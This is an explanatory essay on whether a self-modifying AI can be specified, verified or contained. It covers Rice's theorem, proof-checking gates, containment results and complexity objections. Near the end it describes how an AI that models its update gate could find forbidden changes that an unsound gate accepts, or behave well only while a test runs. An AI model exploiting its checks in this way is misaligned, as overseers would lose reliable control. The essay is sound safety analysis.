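# Specifying and predicting a self-modifying AI, compared with verifying complex software

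## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Provably safe AI is the idea that the builders of an advanced AI should have a mathematical proof, before they switch it on, that it will not do certain kinds of harm. The idea borrows from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program meets a written requirement instead of only testing it. Engineers have done this for some serious software, including the core of an operating system. Since the early 2000s, people have disagreed about whether anyone could do it for a machine that outthinks its builders and rewrites its own code.

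The critics' strongest argument is that nobody can shape an advanced AI in advance, or foresee its conduct, with the confidence that the stakes demand. They point out that such an AI would be more complex than any organism that evolution has produced, and nobody can work out even from a mouse's genome what the mouse will do in the next hour. Unlike a mouse, the AI would also change its own design, so whatever its builders had learned about it would go out of date. It would do this at electronic speed, leaving them no time to learn it again.

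That argument contains three separate claims, about complexity, self-modification and speed. Complexity would make a proof difficult even if the system never changed, because a proof needs a model of the system, and that model might be too large for anyone to write down. Self-modification would be a problem even for a tiny program, because a theorem about its current code covers only that code. Speed matters only where someone has to finish checking one change before the next takes effect. The three problems make each other worse, which is why the objection seems so strong, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

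The objection also calls two different tasks infeasible: specifying, which means stating precisely what the system must or must not do, and predicting, which means working out what it will do. One can be feasible without the other. Nobody knows which move a strong chess program will play next, yet the requirement that it play only legal moves can be stated exactly and proved. A lending program's output can be exactly predictable while its owners still cannot agree on what "fair" would require of it.

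For an AI with wide powers, specifying its goals may be a worse problem than predicting its behavior. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at or above human level across many domains. It reports that moral philosophy has found no satisfactory formal statement of human values. It gives the example of a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. Such a machine might alter people's brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy, and even a flawless proof that it pursues its goal would not rule this out.

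### Where the dispute came from

The demand for proof came mainly from the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its early design programme, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), set out to analyse and design "benevolent goal architectures". The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself.

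Hibbard made an early complaint about specification in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He found that the institute's design recommendations gave no rigorous standard for key terms, including "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". He also noted that only a machine that was already superintelligent could apply the institute's definition of friendliness. His concern was political, that rich organisations would define the loose terms to suit themselves, but a verifier would find the same gap in the specification.

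The claim about self-change was also familiar by then. Sotala (2007), in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, lists the argument that a superintelligence could rewrite itself to remove human tampering, and answers that being able to do this is no reason to want to. An AI whose main motive is to be friendly would see removing that motive as a setback. Sotala agrees with the objection that "Friendliness" is too vague, and says that researchers did not yet know what they should be building.

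*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) set out the institute's position. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues sought a guarantee about what the agent is trying to do instead of a guarantee about outcomes. They wrote that inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, cannot show whether it will win, but might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. They thought strong guarantees of this kind were possible because code runs on a chip, an almost perfectly deterministic environment, and necessary because a self-improving AI may have to make a million code changes in a row, none of them catastrophic. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all million would be about 37 per cent.

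The best-known reply came from Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the institute while it helped fund his OpenCog project. In an October 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he attacked the claim, which he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He doubted both this claim and the possibility of such a design. He argued that human values are too fuzzy to be turned into the mathematically precise goal that a proof would need. He also very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would stay near its original goal, since he suspected that general intelligence on limited hardware involves some fundamental unpredictability. He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers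 and robot butlers, studying their ethics by experiment, and using the results to decide what to do next.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt, added a third difficulty. If the proof depends on facts about the physical world, somebody has to formalise the physical world too.

The programme continued despite all this. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) still called for systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement".

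No one can say with confidence who first made the comparison with evolved organisms. Sotala's fourteen objections do not include it. The nearest early text is an essay on "artilects" (artificial intellects) by Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains, which was online by March 1999. He wrote that people could never be sure of the artilects' attitudes, given their "unfathomable complexity and possible 'Darwinian' self modification". He mentions evolution only as a way the machines might change, and does not compare them with any organism. In *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, which a reader reposted on a game developers' forum, he adds that no one can predict what such a creature will do, because too many circuits interact in too many unanticipated ways.

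Sotala drew the opposite lesson from evolution. He wrote that evolved minds are hopelessly interdependent, whereas a builder can make a digital mind in modules and rewrite one part at a time. On that view, a machine could be more complex than any organism and still be easier to analyse, provided that somebody designed it for analysis, which is a lot to assume.

### A program that moves money

The vocabulary of verification is easiest to learn from a small example, such as a program that keeps balances for *n* accounts, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, with total *T* = *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ. Its only routine moves an amount *m* from account *i* to account *j*. The routine checks that *m* is not negative and that account *i* holds at least *m*, then subtracts *m* from *b*ᵢ, and then adds *m* to *b*ⱼ.

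A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. Each requirement in it is a property. For example, a bank would want transfers neither to create nor to destroy money, so the total must always be *T*. This property is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The total is *T* before any transfer, and each transfer subtracts *m* from one account and adds *m* to another, changing the total by −*m* + *m* = 0, so the total is still *T* after any number of transfers. This argument is a small example of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the model covers.

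Now suppose a programmer tidies the routine to read both balances before writing either. It stores *x* = *b*ᵢ and *y* = *b*ⱼ, then sets *b*ᵢ to *x* − *m* and *b*ⱼ to *y* + *m*. If someone transfers money from an account to itself, the second write overwrites the first, and the balance ends at *y* + *m*, which is *m* too high. With 1,000 accounts, a tester who tries 100 transfers between randomly chosen accounts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing that case. Anyone attempting the proof would find the error at once, because the algebra only works when *i* and *j* differ.

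Testing checks only a sample of the behaviours that a proof would cover in full, and it leaves more of them unchecked as a system gains possible states. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction from about 2014, quotes engineers of autonomous aircraft who had concluded that testing every state and every range of inputs was becoming impossible.

The proof still assumes, without proving, that the processor subtracts correctly, that the compiler translated the code faithfully, that no other program writes to the balances, that numbers never grow too large for the memory that holds them, and that the power does not fail between the subtraction and the addition. The hardware, tools and assumptions that a proof relies on but does not verify are its trusted base. Engineers can shrink this base, for instance by verifying the compiler, but they cannot eliminate it.

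Goertzel's IEET essay stressed that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, and that physicists might revise even the physics. MIRI does not dispute this, and its introduction describes formal proofs about AGI as only "especially strong probabilistic evidence". *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a post critical of the institute, adds that a friendliness proof might contain an error. So the two sides disagree about whether a proof worth having is achievable, not really about absolute certainty.

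The example also shows the specification problem. A program that moves every customer's savings into one thief's account keeps the total at *T*, and so does a program that does nothing. The bank needs further properties, such as that only the owner can start a transfer and that every valid request goes through. For a bank, the list is long, but people can write it. MIRI distinguishes verification, which raises confidence that a system matches its specification, from requirements work, which is finding out what the specification should contain. It put most of its effort into requirements.

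### When the program rewrites itself

The same program might also improve its transfer routine, perhaps to make it faster, by occasionally writing a new routine to replace the old one. The earlier proof would then no longer help, because it covered only the old routine. The owners could prove each new routine correct by hand, but the speed claim matters here, since the program may write routines faster than people can read them.

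The usual way out is a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The proof then concerns a stronger invariant: the total is *T*, *and* the installed routine preserves the total on every input. A transfer keeps this true because the installed routine is a good one. A rewrite keeps it true because the gate admits only good ones. To make the argument stand up, the owners have to prove four things:

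- the original routine preserves the total;
- the gate never accepts a routine that fails to;
- the program has no other way to change the routine, the balances or the gate;
- the swap happens between transfers and leaves the balances alone.

The owners do their proof once, before the first rewrite, so nobody has to guess what the five-hundredth routine will look like. The speed claim now depends only on how quickly the gate can check each rewrite and whether anyone will tolerate the wait.

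The gate contains a checker, which is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the required property and complete if it never rejects one that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. But by Rice's theorem, no checker can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial property of behaviour and also guarantee an answer for every possible program, as Yampolskiy notes in arguing that AI is unpredictable. The bank needs only soundness for safety, because an incomplete gate just rejects some good routines.

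In one practical design, the program submits a proof with each new routine, and the gate only has to check the proof line by line. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Nonsentient Optimizers* made a version of the complexity claim, arguing that no system as intelligent as we are can come with a proof that it never does certain things, because "we are not complicated enough" to understand the proof. With a mechanical checker, nobody needs to understand the proof, but people do need to understand the statement it proves. That statement is one line for the bank but could be much longer for an AI that acts in the world, so the objection still has some force when applied to specifications.

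Everything above assumes that the program cannot modify the gate. If the program may replace the gate too, the owners must also show that every new gate is sound, including gates that later gates will approve. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had this harder case in mind. It was willing to let a self-modifying AI introduce occasional errors into its speech synthesis, but wanted strong assurance about the module that approves self-modifications.

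Proving a property, then, differs from predicting every action, and the literature on AI makes similar distinctions. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* presents the argument that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would have to be superintelligent too, and replies that a person who knows its goals can still predict that it will probably reach them. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* makes a similar point about code in general. The only way to learn the output of a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input, is to run it. Most programs are only partly like that, and some regularities in their behavior can be analyzed before they run.

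The bank's guarantee is easier to prove than the one critics have in mind, though, because it concerns numbers in the program's own memory. "Never causes a death" is a claim about the outside world, so proving it would require a world model, a mathematical description of the environment used to work out what an action would cause. This is Goertzel's third difficulty again, and a gate does not remove it.

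### What self-modification looks like in 2026

The early texts mostly imagined a "seed AI", a program that reads and edits its own source code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguished software that only changes itself, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection, from software that tunes itself and software that keeps improving its ability to improve. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the last kind. He also distinguished direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from indirect self-improvement, where people or other systems share the work. Self-modification in 2026 takes three forms, none of which quite matches the seed AI.

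In the most common form of self-modification, an agent (a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools) edits its own instructions, stored notes and tools, while the underlying model stays the same. These changes can come within seconds of each other, so the speed claim is most pressing here. They are also the easiest to inspect, because they consist of text and ordinary code. A gate could check a new tool much as it would check the bank's new transfer routine. It couldn't check a rewritten English instruction that way, because no mathematical definition determines what the model will do in response.

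A model can also update its weights, the many numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, for example by training further on its own past work. Such an update may change all of the numbers slightly at once. A reviewer has no edited line to look at, and nobody has a short statement of what any one number is for. In this case, the objection depends mostly on the complexity claim.

In the last form, which is slower and larger, a model helps to train its successor. It writes training code, produces or grades training examples, runs experiments and proposes designs, while people still make many of the decisions. In Yampolskiy's terms this is indirect. The successor may share no weights with the older model, so a proof about the older model would not automatically apply to it. However, a large training run takes weeks or months and somebody has to approve the release, which leaves more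 opportunity for checking than if a machine rewrote itself at electronic speed.

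## The view that general theorems rule out verification

A gate that vets an AI's proposed changes is itself a program that checks other programs. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such program can be right in every case. Some critics think this settles the dispute. They argue that if no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, then nobody can verify a machine that may turn itself into any program, however good the engineering becomes.

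### Halting and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can read any program *P* and any input *x* and always report correctly whether *P* halts on *x* or runs for ever. If such a program *H* existed, it could be used to write a second program, *D*, which takes the text of any program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* halts when its input is its own text. *D* then loops for ever if *H* reports that *P* halts, and halts if *H* reports that *P* runs for ever. When *D* is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* reports, so *H* is wrong. The halting problem is therefore called undecidable.

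In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a transfer routine in the bank program keeps the bank's total at *T*. For any program *M* and input *x*, we could write a routine that runs *M* on *x*, ignores the result, and then adds one pound to the first account. If *M* never halts, the routine never reaches its second step and the total stays at *T*. If *M* halts, the total rises by a pound. We could therefore tell from the checker's answer whether *M* halts on *x*, and since *M* and *x* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for other properties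 if the second step is replaced with a program that differs in that property from one that never halts.

Both theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, someone could therefore find out whether a program halts by running it for that long. But one kilobyte of memory allows a number of states more than 2,400 digits long, so the memory limit doesn't help an engineer in practice.

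### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues modelled a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, a controller must block *R* whenever running it on *D* would harm people and let it run otherwise, so the controller needs a procedure that always predicts harm correctly. They showed that no such procedure exists with the same proof as the bank argument, replacing the extra pound with harm to people. They wrote a program that runs an arbitrary program on an arbitrary input and then calls a harmful routine, HarmHumans(). This program does harm exactly when the arbitrary program halts on that input, so a perfect predictor of harm would solve the halting problem.

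The program in that proof is not a superintelligence, so to extend the result to one, the authors assumed that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input may include any program, and that at least one harmful action is available to it. Predicting it would then be as hard as predicting all programs at once. They concluded that containment is incomputable, and that at best people will have to accept some error rate, perhaps a very small one, in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The title of the Max Planck Society's summary for the public, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond this conclusion.

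Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which makes the obvious reply that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that their code meets its specification despite Rice's theorem.

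CSER also argued that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines, since useful problems are not arbitrary. This is harder to defend now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run new code. But a machine can run arbitrary code without giving that code access to every action. For example, an interpreter could run any program in a closed region of memory but contain no instruction for using a network. No general method can determine which of those programs will halt, but a proof that the interpreter never opens a network connection could be short. HarmHumans() is unpredictable only because arbitrary code determines whether the machine reaches it. Designers may be able to keep arbitrary code from controlling network access. It is much harder to see how they could keep it from causing harm through conversation, because a machine that answers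 questions has to send its answers to somebody.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the machine but rejected the idea. They said formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness, and they offer no theorem for it.

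### Choosing programs that can be checked

Others accept the theorem and still favour restriction. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they describe a family of provably aligned AIs that designers could build from a finite set of proven operations. This works for properties that still hold when the operations are combined. For example, if two routines each preserve the bank's total, running one after the other also preserves it. But two orders for chemicals might each be harmless and be dangerous together, so proving each order harmless would not be enough.

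Undecidability disappears if the restriction is tight enough. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a repair agent for tiny programs that take eight yes-or-no inputs and combine them at seven points, each with AND, OR or XOR. The agent is an ordinary search procedure with no neural network. Its gate compares each proposed program with the required answer on all 256 possible input combinations, so the gate is sound and complete. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such programs. Blind search took 1,094 calls to the gate on average, while an agent that learned from the gate's counterexamples needed about 10. Both kinds of search could reach the same programs, so the agent got much better at searching without weakening the check. However, each extra input doubles the number of combinations the gate must check.

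Rice's theorem also covers less than its use in these debates suggests. It applies to what Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls semantic traits, which depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. If a machine has a semantic trait, so does every other machine that computes the same function. Speed is not a semantic trait, because adding useless loops to a program slows it down without changing its answers. Fox proves that a non-trivial trait that includes a time limit is never semantic, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

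Some of these traits are easy to decide. A checker can find out whether a program always halts within 1,000 steps by trying a finite number of cases, because the program can read only a limited amount of its input in that many steps. Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox replies that intelligence plausibly includes a time limit, since people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had needed a year to answer each question. This reply leaves open whether intelligence is decidable, because a trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. For example, "begins with the comment *approved* and preserves the total" is not a semantic trait, since deleting the comment doesn't change what the program does. But it is no easier to check than "preserves the total" alone, because anyone can add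 the comment to any program.

Designers can use Fox's distinction to look for checkable requirements. A requirement about how the machine works, such as how long it runs or which instructions it contains, is more likely to be checkable than one about only its results.

### The price of answering "don't know"

The theorem also doesn't rule out checkers that leave some cases undecided. Many working program-analysis tools return a proof that the program has the property, a counterexample, or "unsure". An AI that gets "unsure" for a proposed change to itself can try a different change.

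Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. They call it trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A safe and trusted system therefore has no chance of solving at least one such problem.

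The simplest version of the proof uses a system *A* that always finishes, and a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own text. If *A* answers that *G* halts, *G* loops forever. Otherwise, *G* halts. If *A* never makes a false claim, it cannot answer that *G* halts, because *G* would then loop forever. So *A* gives some other answer, and *G* halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this argument and conclude that *G* halts, but *A* has to abstain. Retraining *A* to handle *G* doesn't help, because the new system has a *G* of its own.

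Time limits do not remove the problem. For any limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within it. People who trust *A* can prove this in a few lines, but *A* must run for almost the whole period before it can output that answer. They also try a looser definition of safety, which allows *A* to output probabilities as long as they are within 0.25 of the true values. *A* still abstains on a program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

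These limits are real, but they have little to do with whether people can verify an AI. "Safe" here means truthful, and a machine that answers "don't know" about *G* does no harm. The theorem is compatible even with complete success at verification, because Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust in *A* to come from any source, including a proof. The human advantage is also rather small. *A* could print the same argument with "if *A* is safe" at the front, but it could not drop that condition, a difficulty about self-trust that Löb's theorem makes precise. A person would be in the same position with a program written to do the opposite of whatever that person predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not claiming human reasoning is superior, and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice.

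### When the system produces its own successor

CSER's reply depends on the assumption that somebody chooses the program, which is weaker for a self-modifying system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) focuses on this problem in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The preprint accepts that an algorithm can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although this may take impractically long. But if self-modification is a rule that turns each program into its successor, then "stays safe under this rule" is also a property of programs, and Rice's theorem applies to it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which count as narrow AI under the preprint's definitions.

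The first half of that is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The gated bank program can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely, adding fees paid into the bank's own account or new kinds of transfer, and the total will still be *T* after every change, because the gate accepts only routines that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that the gate limits which changes the program can make, and lists this design, known as proof-carrying code, among the methods that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. So the disagreement is over whether a system that installs only provable changes should still be called general. That depends on how many of the valuable changes have proofs, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on that number.

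The preprint also rejects having one AI supervise another, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, had described a similar regress for proofs. Trust in a proof depends on trust in the person or program that checked it, and the last checker in the chain is usually a human, whom nobody can verify. Extra checks raise confidence, but never to 100 per cent.

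Yampolskiy's version has no complete answer, but it doesn't need one, because both sides already accept that certainty is out of reach. Gumbau Mezquita's version looks weaker. A supervisor has to match the system's intelligence only if it must predict what the system will do. A supervisor that checks proofs line by line can be a small, fixed program that people have time to study, and the chain of supervisors ends with that program as the trusted base.

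### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026), the newest and most careful treatment of gates, examines whether an automatic gate can recognise improvements. In the paper, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. An update from program *p* to program *q* is an improvement if *q* has the higher score. The gate reads both programs and always finishes with "accept" or "reject".

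Their Theorem 1 is that no gate can be both sound and complete when it checks for improvement. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now write *q* so that, on input 0, it runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects. To do this, *q* needs a copy of its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0, which is no improvement on *p*, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, which is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

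Moser and colleagues admit that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the explicit candidate, which uses the gate's own verdict against it. A second theorem covers a gate with the easier job of finding one improvement in a list, if the list contains any, instead of judging every candidate. This gate fails too, even if it can read the program that generates the list, because that program can put the same trick first and fill the rest of the list with copies of *p*. Moser and colleagues have published versions of both proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

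Theorem 1 also limits gates that make random choices. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and has at most a one-in-three chance of error on every pair of programs. For a given pair, there are only finitely many sequences of coin flips, so an ordinary program could work through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that probability is at least one half. That program would never make a mistake, contradicting Theorem 1. So for every randomised gate that always finishes, there are candidates on which it errs more than a third of the time. The argument does not show how often such candidates turn up in practice, which matters for statistical gates.

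Repeating the check does not solve this problem. On a restricted class of programs, a randomised gate can have an error probability of at most one in three. Lu shows that a majority vote over *N* independent runs then reduces the error probability to at most e^(−*N*/18), which is under 0.4 per cent for 101 runs. The vote makes the gate's verdicts more reliable but does not change which candidates it tends to accept. The formula also does not apply to a panel of AI judges that share blind spots, because their verdicts are not independent.

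A designer with a sound gate loses little by rejecting the candidate *q*. Once rejected, *q* outputs 1, and so does a one-line program that prints 1. The proposer can submit that program instead, and a gate that checks proofs will accept it. Not every lost improvement can be replaced so easily. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof will miss infinitely many real improvements, but those could include nearly all the useful ones or hardly any of them.

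### What time limits recover

Moser and colleagues then show how to restore both guarantees. The gate considers only a fixed number of candidates, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and counts any that has not finished as a failure. It can then ensure that it picks only a candidate that scores higher than the current program under the time limit, and that it always finds one if one exists within the budget.

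The trick with *q* stops working because *q* has to run the gate inside itself. The gate has to run the candidates for the full time limit, so it takes longer than the limit, and *q* times out and scores 0. This depends on the gate having more computing time than the programs it examines.

But the guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but so slowly that it runs out of time on each. Every update makes one slow task fast and gives up on another:

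| Update | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate applies its standard correctly and accepts all five updates, but the final program solves half as many tasks as the first. In this example, nobody is trying to fool the gate, and no program refers to itself.

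The authors recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the tasks that a program solves slowly and show when an update loses them. They say it is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the timetable. Another remedy for this series is a gate that accepts an update only with a proof that no solved task is lost. The programs are so simple that a short proof would establish what each one does on each task, however slowly, so this gate would block the first update. A proof, if someone can find one, can cover behaviour that no test has time to reach.

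### Whether the argument singles out AI

The theorems apply to every program, including spreadsheets, web browsers and seL4. If they ruled out verifying an AI, they would also rule out verifying these programs, some of which engineers have verified. So the argument needs an extra premise that is true of advanced AI and false of ordinary software.

The ability to run any program doesn't rule out verification, because an operating system has that ability and its developers can still prove things about the operating system itself. Taking the whole world as input is a more serious difference, but it makes the specification and the world model hard to write, which is a separate problem from the one Rice's theorem addresses. Self-modification is a better candidate, but the bank's gate shows that a system can change without limit and keep a proven property.

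AI does differ from other complex software in how its programs are produced. An engineer who wants a proof can write code with the proof in mind and can usually explain why the code should work, which provides the basis for the proof. Nobody writes the weights of a trained neural network this way, and a future system's successors may also come from a search that selects for performance and not for clarity. Rice's theorem implies that no general tool will supply the missing explanation in every case, though it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. CSER's reply that people can choose a program they understand therefore holds only for developers who make that choice and accept any loss in performance.

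### When the proposer can model the gate

An AI that proposes its own changes may also know, or learn, how the gate works. Moser and colleagues describe how it could learn this by questioning the gate, studying which earlier proposals the gate accepted, or reading the gate's comments. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the trick with *q* harder, but the bad candidate still exists, and every verdict gives the proposer a little more information for finding it. A gate that changes with each use has a different bad candidate in each state. The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't ensure that the person will be right.

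How much this matters depends on which guarantee the designers gave up. If the gate is sound but incomplete, even a proposer that understands it perfectly cannot get a forbidden program through. It can only cause its own good ideas to be rejected, by presenting them in a form the gate doesn't accept. If the gate is a test suite, a reward model (a neural network trained to score outputs) or an AI reviewer, it is probably unsound, and a proposer that understands it can search for forbidden programs that it accepts. For example, a candidate that has information about the length of an hour-long test can behave well for that hour and misbehave afterwards.

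A proposer can still get an unwanted change through a sound gate if the specification has a gap or the trusted base has an error. The theorems do not show that either flaw must exist, though a proof cannot rule out both.

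## The view that such a system would be too complex to predict

Rice's theorem does not rule out finding a safety proof for a particular AI. Many critics doubt that anybody ever would find one, because the machine would have too many interacting parts for people to predict what it will do. They offer no theorem and argue mostly from experience with brains, neural networks and simulations.

Goertzel suspects that general intelligence on limited hardware must be partly unpredictable. He bases this on neuroscience and on his own practical and theoretical work on AGI. He does not define this unpredictability or derive it from the limit on resources, so the claim is an experienced AGI developer's hunch. His IEET essay also mentions GOLEM, a design of his that might be provably safe but would need so much computation that nobody could build it. If he is right about GOLEM, a generally intelligent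 system could in principle be proved safe, and the remaining question is how much extra computation a provably safe design would need.

De Garis was blunter in an essay for a transhumanist magazine, summarised in 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012). He expected machines with near-human intelligence to be huge neural networks modelled on the brain. He thought they would be too complex to understand, so people could learn what one does only by running it, which would be too late if it was hostile. Genetic algorithms, which produce programs by random variation and selection, would make this problem worse. He also feared that cosmic rays could "mutate" a friendly machine by disturbing its molecule-sized circuits.

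Cosmic rays are the least serious of these concerns, because engineers can store data with redundant bits and correct the errors, and a random error is much more likely to break a machine than to give it a coherent new goal. It would be "too late" only if the machine's first run happened somewhere it could do serious harm. De Garis also expected that such machines would not run on ordinary deterministic computers, but the large neural networks of 2026 run on ordinary digital chips. Determinism alone does not make a machine easy to predict, however.

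In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) tried to explain where the unpredictability would come from. SL4 was a mailing list about superintelligence, and his main opponent there was Yudkowsky. He drew on the study of complex systems, which consist of many simple units that influence one another and adapt. Most such systems become chaotic and some freeze, but a few develop orderly large-scale patterns, and nobody seems able to derive those patterns mathematically from the rules for the single units. He complained that AI designers choose small-scale rules that resemble the reasoning they want from the whole machine, then assume the whole machine will reason that way. Proving the core of a design predictable would help them little, in his view, because the complexity would enter through the parts that learn from the world. He concluded that if working AGIs are complex systems,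 nobody can absolutely guarantee that one is friendly. He thought the signs that they are complex were overwhelming, but he admitted he might be wrong and left room for weaker evidence of friendliness.

### A game that somebody has to play out

Loosemore's example was Life, a game that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one fixed rule. The grid is unlimited, and each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

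In Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern of five live cells called the R-pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps. It then settles into 116 live cells, which form scattered debris and six small shapes that travel away forever. People found these numbers by running the game, and nobody knows how to derive them from the starting pattern without running it.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than going through the steps. Conway's Game of Life has no general shortcut, because people have built working computers inside it, and a method that always skipped ahead in Life would also skip ahead in any program. But some of its patterns are easy to predict. A small travelling shape called a "glider" moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after four million steps it will be a million cells away, unless it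 hits something.

Loosemore argued that nobody will ever find equations that derive all of the regular forms in the Game of Life from its rules. He may well be right, but a safety proof requires much less. For example, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours, so influence travels at most one cell per step, and the R-pentomino cannot have affected anything 1,200 cells away by step 1,103.

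A designer can also change the rules to get a permanent guarantee. Suppose the cells of a closed rectangular wall always stay dead, and every cell outside the wall starts dead. Each outside cell has only wall cells and other outside cells as neighbours, all of them dead. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive, so no outside cell ever will. This proof holds for every pattern inside the wall, including those that nobody can predict.

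Irreducibility becomes a problem, though, if a live cell at one particular spot inside the wall opens a valve. Whether the valve ever opens depends on the whole history of the pattern, and the only way to find out may be to run it.

### Whether anyone can model a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, start from a similar view of complex systems and conclude that AGI is impossible. They argue that building AGI would require a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system, which would need a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour. In their view, nobody can make such a model of a complex system like the brain. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and rule out even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

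Critics of provable safety cannot simply adopt this argument, because if its conclusion were true, there would be no superintelligence to verify. They could keep the premise about modelling and drop the weaker premise about emulation. Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training them on text and tasks, without first having to model a brain.

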